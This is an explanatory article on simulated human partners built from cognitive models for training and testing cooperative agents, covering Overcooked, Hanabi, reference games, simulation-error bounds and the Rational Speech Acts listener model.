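# Simulated human partners built from cognitive models for training and testing coordinating agents

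## Why agents are trained and tested with simulated people

A simulated partner is a program that takes a person's place when researchers train or test an artificial agent. Researchers use simulated partners when the agent has to work with someone, for example in a shared kitchen or a cooperative card game, because success then depends on what the partner does. Some simulated partners are statistical models fitted to recordings of people. Others are built from a cognitive model, which is an explicit account of how people perceive, infer or choose. The parameters of a cognitive model have a psychological meaning, such as a reaction time or a dislike of losses.

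The practical reason for simulating people is that reinforcement learning needs so much experience. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to increase the reward. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 3 billion steps of practice in the cooking game Overcooked, equivalent to 15 million games of 200 steps. They then tested the agents with 73 people, each of whom played 200 steps with each agent.

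The mismatch between how much play agents train on and how much people can supply dates back to at least 2019. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports about 18,000 steps of human play for each kitchen, while some of its agents trained for 5 to 11 million steps. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes running one learning method on the card game Hanabi for 20 billion steps, which the researchers estimated took up to 100 years of processor time.

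### Three test settings

Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game, puts two cooks in a small grid kitchen. They place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. The coordination problem depends on the kitchen's layout. In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a circular corridor and collide if they go round in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone.

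Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The group tries to build five coloured stacks, each in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A third wrong play ends the game with a score of 0. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. Hints use up shared tokens, and there are too few to describe every card, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners will play a card that a hint has only partly identified, because they assume the teammate had a reason to mention it.

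In a reference game, a speaker and a listener see the same few objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker says a word, the listener picks an object, and both score if the pick is right. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The word "blue" fits two of them, but a listener may reason that a speaker who meant the circle would have said "circle", and so choose the blue square.

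### Self-play and private conventions

The easiest substitute for a human partner is a copy of the agent itself. This method, called self-play, searches for the policy π that maximizes J(π, π), where J(π₁, π₂) is the average total reward when policies π₁ and π₂ play together. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. But cooperative games often allow several conventions, which are ways to coordinate that succeed because both partners expect them. Self-play settles on one of these for no reason that an outsider could reconstruct.

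*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Copies of an agent that train together, a method called self-play, can settle on any lever and score every time, whereas two strangers who choose at random match one time in ten. If one lever pays only 0.9 points, strangers do best by choosing it because it is the only one that stands out, but agents trained through self-play never choose it.

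Cross-play measures the problem by pairing agents that did not train together. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Similarly, in the Coordination Ring kitchen, some of Zhang and colleagues' separately trained agents set off clockwise from one spot while others went counterclockwise.

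People also do badly with such agents. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with a leading self-play agent of the time and one with an agent trained by their own method, other-play, which shuffles the colour labels during training so that a convention tied to one colour stops working. The players averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. (They kept their points after a third mistake, which is more lenient than the official rule.) The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play, where its partners were agents from other runs of the same set-up, so a respectable cross-play score did not ensure that it would play well with people.

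Zero-shot coordination usually means working with a new partner without practicing together first, but usage varies. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for partners trained with the same algorithm, and calls the wider problem, which includes human partners, ad hoc teamplay.

Besides clashing conventions, unfamiliar situations caused much of the agents' earlier failure with new partners. An agent can learn to handle these situations without learning anything about its partner's habits. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained agents purely by self-play but started practice games from positions that had come up between different agents. The average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193 in the Forced Coordination kitchen, close to the self-play score of 200, and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. Their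 new version of the game restricts what each cook can see and hides some information from one of them, so that practice in more situations is no longer enough.

In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, agents trained by plain self-play score 172 with a copy of themselves but only 36 with agents from other training runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores as a baseline for policies that language models write as program code and revise after trial games with copies of themselves. In the same kitchen, policies from separate runs of one model averaged 197 when paired. So agents can now be made compatible with each other on this benchmark without any model of a human. The study doesn't show whether they work well with people, because all its test partners were programs.

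### Why a partner's mistakes matter

Overcooked, Hanabi and the reference game are common-payoff games, in which every player receives the same reward. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show why a shared reward changes what an agent must know about the other player. In each tree, the agent first chooses a branch, and a person then chooses the outcome.

In the competitive tree, the person wants the agent's score to be low. The agent assumes the person will play perfectly and takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, the agent again assumes perfect play and takes the branch that leads to 8 points. The person makes a mistake, and both get 1. Overestimating an opponent's skill doesn't hurt a competitive agent, because the opponent's mistakes help it. A teammate's mistake lowers the shared score,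 and lowers it most when the agent's plan doesn't allow for it.

The agent needs a best response, the policy that earns the most with a given partner. For a partner with policy π_H, this is the π that maximizes J(π, π_H). The best response can change with the partner, even if the rules of the game stay the same.

A common way to describe an imperfect partner is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often. Let Q(a) be the total reward that the person can expect after action a. The probability of choosing a is then

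P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain.

In the branch where the person chooses between 8 points and 1, β = 0.5 gives odds of exp(0.5 × 7), or about 33 to 1, in favour of the better option. The person therefore takes it 97% of the time, and the branch is worth 7.8 points on average. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 2 to 1, the person takes the better option 67% of the time, and the branch is worth 5.7 points. If the agent also has a safe branch that pays 6 points whatever the person does, its best response is to rely on the person when β is above about 0.13 and take the safe branch when β is lower. An agent whose designer has set β too high will repeatedly end up with 1 point.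 β can only be interpreted relative to the units of reward, because if every payoff doubles, half the β describes the same behaviour.

### The training loop

Once a partner model exists, the training procedure is short. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives an example using a landing game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters. The partners have reaction delays and limits of perception taken from research on people.

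1. Draw a partner at random from a pool of 45, each with its own delays and perceptual limits.
2. At every time step, give the partner its delayed and coarsened view of the game and obtain its action.
3. Combine this with the agent's action, advance the game by one step, and record the reward.
4. Use the recorded experience to update the agent. The partner's policy stays fixed.
5. Begin a new episode with a newly drawn partner, and repeat.

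Steps 2 and 3 turn a problem with two players into a problem with one. As Carroll and colleagues put it for their own version of the loop, the partner's choice of action becomes part of the dynamics of the environment. If T(s′ | s, a, h) is the probability that situation s leads to s′ when the agent does a and the partner does h, then the agent in effect faces

T_H(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_H(h | s) T(s′ | s, a, h),

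an average over the partner's possible actions, weighted by how likely the partner is to take each. Any standard learning algorithm for a single agent can work with that. (A partner with delayed reactions also depends on earlier situations, which the designer then has to count as part of s.)

When the pool of partners is varied, the agent must work out from its partner's behaviour which one it has drawn. Simmons and colleagues therefore use a network with memory, as do Zhang and colleagues. As an episode went on, Zhang and colleagues could infer the partner's level of training more accurately from their agent's internal state.

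Freezing the simulated partner matters because, if both sides learn at once, they can adapt to each other and end up with a private convention, which Simmons and colleagues call a "secret handshake". The agent also needs some skill before it trains with the partner. Carroll and colleagues found that in most kitchens, an agent trained from scratch beside a competent human model never learned to cook well and let the model earn the reward. So they started with self-play and phased it out, while Simmons and colleagues start from an agent that can already fly.

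### Three uses of a partner model

When the model is used as a training partner, the agent learns by interacting with it in the loop above, and what it learns is fixed in its policy before it works with any person. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained this way did better with recruited players than their self-play agents did.

A planner uses the model to predict what the partner would do after each possible move, then picks the move with the best expected result. For example, FireFlower, a hand-written Hanabi program that Bard and colleagues describe, tries each of its possible actions, applies a probability distribution over the partner's replies, and scores the positions that follow. A designer can replace a planner's partner model without retraining anything, but the planner has to do this computation at every move. Carroll and colleagues could run their planner in only two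 of their five kitchens, and even there they had to remove the randomness from the partner model.

The model can also serve as a test partner. A human proxy is a model fitted to human play that stands in for people when researchers score an agent. Researchers usually build one by behaviour cloning, which fits a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings in two and cloned a model from each half, one for training agents and one for testing them. If they had used the same model for both, an agent might have scored well only because it had learned that model's quirks.

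Dizdarević and colleagues built proxies for human Hanabi players on a much larger scale, because tests with people are costly and hard to reproduce. They cloned policies from 147,621 games on a Hanabi website. Cloned policies tend to fail in situations missing from the recordings, so the researchers trained theirs further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the cloned behaviour. They keep the proxies on a server and allow each registered entrant 1,000 games, which makes it difficult to tune an agent to them. The recorded players all followed one community's written conventions, in various mixtures. A good score with these proxies is therefore evidence that an agent can play well with experienced players of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it can play well with beginners.

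### A complete case: the Ultimatum Game

The idea of training an agent on a cognitive model before it meets real users dates back at least to *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed it for systems such as exercise reminders and driving assistants, and warned that the agent depends on the validity of the cognitive model. Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) named the idea in *Cognitive Models as Simulators* and worked through an example small enough to follow from start to finish.

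In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The game is a bargaining problem and only partly a coordination problem, because both players want a deal but each would like the larger share. Human proposers usually offer about half, which responders almost always accept. Responders often refuse offers below 30% of the sum.

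Nobandegani and colleagues used a cognitive model as the responder. The model compares the offer with what the responder expected to receive, estimates the difference in value from a limited number of mental samples, and accepts if the estimate is positive. In the model, a negative mood increases loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and a positive mood reduces it.

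The proposer is a bandit learner, a simple kind of reinforcement learner that chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, here eleven offers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. For each offer, it counts past acceptances S and refusals F. Before every round, it draws an acceptance rate for each offer from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, multiplies that rate by the value of the money it would keep, and makes the offer with the highest product. Draws vary widely for offers it has rarely made, so it still tries them occasionally. As the counts grow, it settles on the offer that pays best.

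Ten such learners came to favour an offer of 50% over 10,000 rounds with a neutral responder. Over 100,000 rounds, far more than any volunteer would play, learners settled on 60% with a responder in a negative mood and 40% with one in a positive mood. The researchers trained separate learners for each mood, so no agent learned to recognise a mood and respond to it.

They did not test the learners with people, which matters for the 60% offer. If the proposer values money in proportion to its amount, offering 60% earns more on average than offering 50% only when the responder accepts an even split less than four-fifths as often as it accepts 60%. The simulated responder in a bad mood must therefore refuse an even split at least one time in five. The experiments that Nobandegani and colleagues cite show that people in a negative mood refuse low offers more often, but an even split is not a low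 offer. If angry or sad people still accept half, a proposer trained this way gives away an extra tenth of the money each time and gains nothing from it.

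## How errors in a simulated partner bias the agent

Suppose an agent must choose once between relying on a person and hedging. Relying earns 10 points if the person responds correctly and 0 otherwise, while hedging always earns 6. If the person is correct with probability p, relying earns 10p on average, so it is better when p is above 0.6. An agent that trains with a simulated partner who is correct with probability q learns the better choice for q, then makes the same choice with people.

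| Simulated partner correct (q) | People correct (p) | Learned choice | Average score with people | Best possible score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Rely | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Hedge | 6 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | Rely | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The simulated partner is off by 0.3 in every row, but the agent's loss varies. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the agent over-relies on the partner and loses 1 point. With the values swapped, it is too cautious and loses 2. With q = 0.95 and p = 0.65, it loses nothing, because relying is right at both values. An error matters when it changes the agent's decision, so a designer can't say how accurate a simulated partner must be without knowing which decisions depend on it. An error can even help if it offsets a planner's short-sightedness. Close to the threshold, a tiny error can change the decision, but the agent then loses little. With q = 0.61 and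 p = 0.59, it averages 5.9 points instead of 6.

Needless caution is harder to notice than over-reliance. The over-reliant agent averages 8 points in simulation but 5 with people, so testing it with people would expose the problem. The cautious agent averages 6 in both, so the same test would show no gap. Because it never relies on anyone, its games contain no record of how people would have responded, and only deliberately trying the other option would reveal that it is losing 2 points. The simulated partner in the bottom row is good enough for training but misleading for testing, because it predicts a score of 9.5 and the agent scores 6.5 with people.

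Designers can sometimes choose the direction of the error. In the landing game of Simmons and colleagues, the simulated partner could have received the agent's engine command at every frame. The researchers withheld it because such a partner would react more than any person could, and the agent would learn to depend on help that people don't give. Real players can see the engine's exhaust, so the simulated partners have less information than people do, which is the safer error. But the partners corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds on average, while 20 novices who flew the craft alone took 286, so an agent could still learn to count on corrections that come too soon. The planned test with 100 people has not yet taken place.

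Overestimating people's competence made assistants less effective in *AssistanceZero* (2025), where they help someone build a structure block by block. The researchers trained assistants with each of eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational models did worst, and those trained with models that combine planning with imitation of recorded people did best. With the best assistants, more of the structure was complete at the end and the simulated human had done less of the work.

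### How a small error grows over many steps

Most tasks involve many decisions, and what a partner does at one step changes the situations that follow. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on the harm that an error in a model of the environment can do. The lemma applies to simulated partners because a partner's choices are part of the agent's training environment.

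The lemma measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. For a partner who is correct with probability 0.8 and a person who is correct with probability 0.5, the distance is 0.3. Suppose that the game lasts T steps, each step gives a reward between 0 and r_max, the agent's policy π is fixed, and the simulated partner's choices are within ε of the person's in total variation in every situation. The argument has four steps.

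1. Play two games side by side from the same starting position, one with the person and one with the simulated partner, using the same random numbers in both. For example, draw a number between 0 and 1, and let the partner respond correctly if it is below 0.8 and the person if it is below 0.5. They then disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.8. In general, two distributions that are ε apart can share random numbers in such a way that their draws disagree with probability ε.
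2. Until the first disagreement, the two games are identical. Each step adds at most ε to the chance that they have parted, so by step t this chance is at most tε.
3. The rewards at step t can differ only if the games have parted, and then by at most r_max. On average they differ by at most tε r_max.
4. Adding these differences from t = 1 to t = T gives

|J(π, π_H) − J(π, π_S)| ≤ ε r_max T(T + 1)/2,

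where π_H is the person's policy and π_S is the simulated partner's.

This is the possible error when the partner serves as a test. For training, the relevant quantity is regret, the points an agent loses with people because it learned the best response to the wrong partner. Let π* be the best response to people and π̂ the best response to the simulated partner. The regret is

J(π*, π_H) − J(π̂, π_H) = [J(π*, π_H) − J(π*, π_S)] + [J(π*, π_S) − J(π̂, π_S)] + [J(π̂, π_S) − J(π̂, π_H)].

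The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ does at least as well as any other policy with the simulated partner. Each outer bracket compares one policy across two partners, so the bound above applies to it. The regret is therefore at most twice the bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows this for environment models in general.

The result is useful in a game with one step. If ε = 0.01, the simulated score is within 1% of r_max of the real one, and the regret is at most 2% of r_max. In the rely-or-hedge game with ε = 0.3, the error in the score is at most 3 points, exactly the gap between 8 and 5. The regret is at most 6, although the over-reliant agent loses only 1.

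In a game of 400 steps with ε = 0.01, the bound is 802 r_max, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible return is 400 r_max. To guarantee that the simulated score is off by no more than a tenth of that maximum, the partner would have to differ from people in at most about one action in 2,000 in every situation. Even that accuracy is too low for a useful guarantee in Overcooked. A delivery pays 20 points, so r_max is at least 20 and a tenth of the maximum return is at least 800 points, while self-play agents score about 200 in Forced Coordination.

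Part of the bound's looseness comes from the second step of the derivation. At ε = 0.01, the formula's upper bound on the chance that the games have diverged reaches 100% after 100 steps and keeps growing. Lobel and Parr instead use the probability that the games have not diverged, which is at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. With T = 400, this lowers the bound from 802 r_max to about 303 r_max, still about three-quarters of the largest possible return.

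The bound can't be lowered without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In terms of partners, the person works steadily for all 400 steps, but the simulated partner has a 1% chance at each step of stopping for good. The team earns 400 r_max with the person and about 97 r_max on average with the simulated partner. If each stop lasted only one step, the team would average 396 r_max. A partner's rare errors can therefore do great harm if nobody can undo them. For example, a third wrong play in Hanabi ends the game, while a cook who hesitates in Overcooked usually loses only a moment.

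Designers of learned environment models often avoid the problem by simulating only short stretches of play. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions stretches of fewer than ten steps. That is too short for many partner tasks. For example, a soup in Overcooked takes 20 steps to cook. However, errors don't always do much harm in long tasks. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026), an assistant planned how to help a decision maker over 600 rounds, using inputs that the researchers had deliberately distorted. With distortions of 10%, it kept an average of at least 98.4% of its performance for each of four kinds of error.

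### Why training makes matters worse

In the bound, ε is the largest error in any situation, but designers usually know only the average error on recorded human play. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the situations the agent's own policy reaches in simulation. Training changes the policy, which changes the situations included in that average. A simulated partner fitted to games between two people may predict those games well and still be badly wrong in situations that only an agent would create.

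Training also favours plans whose value the simulation overestimates. If the simulated partner is more helpful than people in some situation, the agent learns to seek that situation out, and if the partner is less helpful, the agent learns to avoid it. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 plans that are all worth 6 points with real people, and errors in the partner randomly shift each plan's apparent value, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will seem to be worth about 8.5 points. If one plan were instead worth 7, the agent would usually still choose a different one.

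Suppose a simulated partner in a kitchen task is cloned from recordings of players who step aside for each other. The recordings hold few cases of a cook who stands in a corridor and refuses to move, so the clone has little data on how to respond to one. If it happens to turn back, the agent delivers its soup sooner by pushing through and learns to do so every time. A real person may push too, and then neither gets past. A counterpart in reference games is language drift, in which a trained speaker comes to use words in whatever way its model listener accepts.

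Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average predictive accuracy is therefore the wrong goal for a simulator, because a model can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about an event that a policy can learn to cause repeatedly. They use a policy that searches for the largest gap between simulated and real returns, then use that gap to decide where to correct the simulator. In their experiments on movement control, this reduced prediction error in the situations that mattered for the policy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. For a simulated human partner, the equivalent is to collect new data from people playing with the current agent and refit the partner to it, as Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2019. This requires some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

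An agent can earn higher training rewards with a worse simulated partner. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains agents to carry out tasks for a user played by a language model. It compares a user model at a low temperature, which makes its replies nearly deterministic, with the same model at a high temperature, which makes them varied. Agents trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards sooner, but their competence at the tasks fell as training went on. Agents trained with the varied user did not show this decline.

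### The Overcooked experiments of 2019

Carroll and colleagues measured how much an inaccurate simulated partner hurts an agent's performance in five kitchen layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks get in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a shorter route to a different part of the job. The other layouts were Coordination Ring, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

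Pairs of people recruited online played games of about 1,200 steps. The researchers removed games that were too short and games in which a pair earned less than roughly what one person could earn alone. They kept 12 games for Forced Coordination, 15 for Counter Circuit, 17 for Asymmetric Advantages and 16 for each of the other two kitchens. Removing the weakest pairs makes a model of human play more competent, which means a higher q in the rely-or-hedge game.

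Several agents then played with the human proxy for 400 steps at a time. Some had trained by self-play or in a population of three agents that practised with each other. Another had trained with the clone made from the other half of the recordings. A "gold standard" agent had trained with the proxy itself, so its partner model was exactly right.

The self-play and population agents scored far lower with the proxy than with their usual partners, and had trouble matching even the clone when it was used as the agent. The agent trained with the clone did much better and came closer to the gold standard. (The paper shows the scores only as bar charts.) The remaining gap is an estimate of regret, because this agent and the gold standard played with the same proxy but differed in how accurate their training partners were.

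Planners had worse failures in the two kitchens where the researchers could run them. One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks after every move. It did very well with a copy of itself and badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for an optimal partner and the proxy was much slower. A planner that used the proxy as its partner model did well, but one that used the clone could do much worse, although the clone and the proxy came from the same pool of recordings. That planner often got stuck in a loop with the proxy until the game ended, and the team scored little or nothing. Nothing broke the loop because neither human model had any randomness left. This is close to Lobel and Parr's worst case, in which one wrong prediction eliminates all the reward that would have followed.

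Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one agent, which had trained by self-play, in the population or with the clone. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Over all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant against both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some cases, a person playing with this agent also scored significantly more than two people playing together.

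The pattern was less pronounced than with the proxy, and the evidence for it has some weaknesses. The researchers left out 41 games because they were broken or because the person did not cooperate, often getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). A conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noted that the error bars in one of the submitted charts overlapped in all but two kitchens.

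Carroll and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker effect. First, the clone modelled people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the agent trained with it still had wrong expectations there. Second, people adapt, which the proxy couldn't do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving area even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. This helped the self-play agents most because their habits were the most rigid. The agent trained with the clone could not learn to benefit from people's adaptation, because the clone never adapted. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses a similar error for an algorithm that chooses which information a person considers. Even if its estimate of how the person weighs the information is correct at first, it becomes wrong as the person learns.

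It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the clone's resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues considered whether its erratic behaviour had simply exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, because the population agents and the planners should also have coped with unfamiliar situations, yet did badly. Gessler and colleagues later made the explanation more plausible by showing that practice from more varied positions removes much of the agents' trouble with each other. They also tested the 2019 agents, including the ones that had trained with a human model. In Cramped Room, when the human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

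Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, repeated the comparison with 114 people in their own version of the game. An agent trained with a cloned human again delivered more soups than a self-play agent. But an agent trained with 32 self-play partners, each at three stages of skill, delivered more than both, although none of its partners was modelled on people. So the 2019 results show that a rough human model is a better training partner than a copy of the agent, but not that the most accurate single model is the best one.

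### How much a more accurate partner can recover

When an agent does worse with people than in simulation, only part of the drop comes from bad decisions. In the first row of the table, the agent's score falls from 8 to 5. If it had trained with an accurate simulated partner, it would have learned to hedge and earned 6, so 1 of the 3 lost points is regret. No policy could recover the other 2, because people respond correctly less often than the simulated partner did.

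*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a harder partner from the effect of training with the wrong one. It studied agents that use software tools to serve a customer played by a language model. To make the customer harder to understand, each of its sentences had a 40% chance of being replaced with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated customer had no information about which sentences were replaced. An agent trained with the clear customer completed 53.9% of a set of retail tasks with that customer and 41.2% with the garbled one. On booking tasks, its success rate fell from 85.5% to 74.6%. Training with the garbled customer instead brought no measurable improvement, as those agents completed 39.2% of the retail tasks and 74.8% of the booking tasks with that customer.

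Some of the loss was avoidable, though. Bao and colleagues changed the training method so that before each action the agent wrote down what the task required, what was missing and how it was getting it. They then compared the agent's choices across conversations that had reached the same point. Success on the booking tasks rose to 81.5% with this method and the garbled customer. The limit here was how much the learning method could gain from practice with an accurate partner.

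In open conversation, a more accurate partner did help. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. When the simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, the assistant's reward rose during training, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulated user was the same language model further trained on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 58.1% of the time.

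Neither study used a cognitive model, but the second supports the conclusion from the rely-or-hedge game. Suh and colleagues compared the two trained assistants by type of task on a benchmark built from real conversations. In creative writing, where a good answer depends on what the user wants, the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. The difference was not significant in mathematics and programming, where the right answer is mostly the same for every user.

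## Building a pragmatic listener to train a speaker

An agent that talks to people must choose how much to say in each message. A short message relies on the listener to work out what it leaves open, while a longer one is safer but takes more time. The agent can learn when a short message is enough by practising with a simulated listener. One cognitive model for such a listener is Rational Speech Acts (RSA), which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In RSA, speakers choose words and listeners interpret them by reasoning about each other.

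### The equations

The model starts with a literal listener, L0, who knows only what words mean:

L0(o | w) ∝ ⟦w⟧(o) P(o)

Here o is an object and w is a word. The term ⟦w⟧(o) is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it isn't. P(o) is the probability, before anyone speaks, that the speaker means that object. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the values by their total gives probabilities.

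The speaker S1 chooses words with L0 in mind:

S1(w | o) ∝ exp(α(log L0(o | w) − cost(w)))

The logarithm is 0 when L0, given the word, assigns the object probability 1. It is minus infinity when the word is false of the object, so S1 never chooses a false word. The cost represents effort, measured for example by the length of the message. This is Boltzmann rationality, with α in place of β controlling how reliably S1 picks the best word.

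The pragmatic listener, L1, uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the word to what S1 probably meant:

L1(o | w) ∝ S1(w | o) P(o)

Papers number the levels differently. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, call this listener level 2 because they also consider a simpler listener who reasons about a speaker choosing true words at random. That simpler listener is called a first-order listener below.

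In the reference game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, each object is equally likely to be the target, and the speaker can say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", all with the same utterance cost. When the target is the blue circle, "circle" fits only that object and "blue" fits two, so S1 gives them weights of 1 and 0.5^α. It chooses "blue" with probability 1/3 at α = 1 and 1/17 at α = 4. When the target is the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so S1 chooses each half the time, whatever α is.

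| Object | L0 hears "blue" | S1 says "blue" (α = 1) | L1 hears "blue" (α = 1) | S1 says "blue" (α = 4) | L1 hears "blue" (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
| Blue circle | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.40 | 0.059 | 0.105 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any α, L1 picks the blue square with probability (2^α + 1)/(2^α + 3).

### What the speaker learns

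Suppose an agent has to get its listener to pick the blue square. It earns 1 point for success and loses 0.2 points for using a second word. Assume that every listener understands "blue square" and that L1's set of possible messages doesn't include it. The two-word message then earns 0.8 points with any listener.

During training, the simulated listener answers each message by drawing an object from its L1 probabilities. With an α = 4 listener, "blue" earns 0.895 on average, so the agent learns to say "blue" (or "square", which earns the same). A person who takes words literally picks the blue square only half the time, so the agent earns 0.5 with that person, whereas "blue square" would have earned 0.8.

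With an α = 1 listener, the average reward for saying "blue" is 0.6, and the agent learns to use both words. It switches to "blue" alone when α rises above log₂ 7 (about 2.81), the point where L1 understands "blue" 80% of the time.

This kind of simulated listener prevents the crudest form of language drift. L1 never picks an object that the word doesn't describe, so the agent can't learn to say "green" for the blue square. But the agent can still learn to expect listeners to infer more than people do.

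### Alternatives and word meanings

L1's interpretation of "blue" depends on what else the speaker could have said. If the designer leaves "circle" out of the vocabulary, S1 has to say "blue" for the blue circle. L1 then picks the blue square only a third of the time and favors the blue circle instead.

Adding alternative utterances also changes what the agent learns. If the listener knows that the speaker could have named both colour and shape, at an extra cost of 0.2, then at α = 4 it expects S1 to usually say "blue square" for the blue square. Hearing only "blue" is therefore weaker evidence for the blue square, and the probability L1 gives it falls from 0.895 to 0.72. This is less than the reward of 0.8 for saying "blue square", so the agent trained with this listener uses both words, although α hasn't changed.

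In ordinary language, the designer can't list every alternative description. *Learning from omission* (McDowell and Goodman, 2019) used a language model trained on people's descriptions to propose a few for each object in view, then added the one the speaker had used. The comparison therefore rarely includes uncommon phrases.

They also replaced the hand-written table of meanings, or lexicon, with a neural network, because a table of ones and zeros works for squares and circles but not for shades of blue. The network takes a description and an object and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well they fit. L0 uses that number in place of ⟦w⟧(o), and the rest of RSA stays the same.

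The network learned from games in which one person described a colour and another had to pick it out of three. When McDowell and Goodman trained the network as a literal listener and added RSA only for the test, it picked the right colour 86.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% when they trained it through the RSA equations. In a harder game with grids of coloured squares, training through RSA raised accuracy from 54.6% to 62.0%. It helps because the network can also learn about "blue" when a speaker says "dark blue". The speaker passed over the shorter description, presumably because it also fitted one of the other colours.

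People scored 90% on the colours and 93% on the grids. As a training partner, the grid listener would therefore have misunderstood many messages that people understand, and taught a speaker to give more detail than people need. A neural lexicon also can't guarantee that false words are ruled out, because the network scores any string of words, and a trained speaker can exploit its mistakes.

### How deeply people reason

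In Frank and Goodman's 2012 experiment, RSA's predictions for listeners correlated almost perfectly with their bets on which object the speaker meant (r = 0.99), but most trials did not test reasoning about the speaker. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that only about 17% of the trials were like the blue-square game, where such reasoning can identify the target. In about a third, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, reasoning could not help.

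Sikos and colleagues found that RSA did no better than a literal listener who also took account of how much each object stood out, across three experiments in which each person played a single round. Earlier results that they reprint show why. Listeners saw a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, and RSA predicts that they will tend to choose the green circle whether they hear "green" or "circle". Of those who heard "green", 64% chose it, but only 35% of those who heard "circle" did. The rest of that group chose the blue circle, which stood out as the only blue object.

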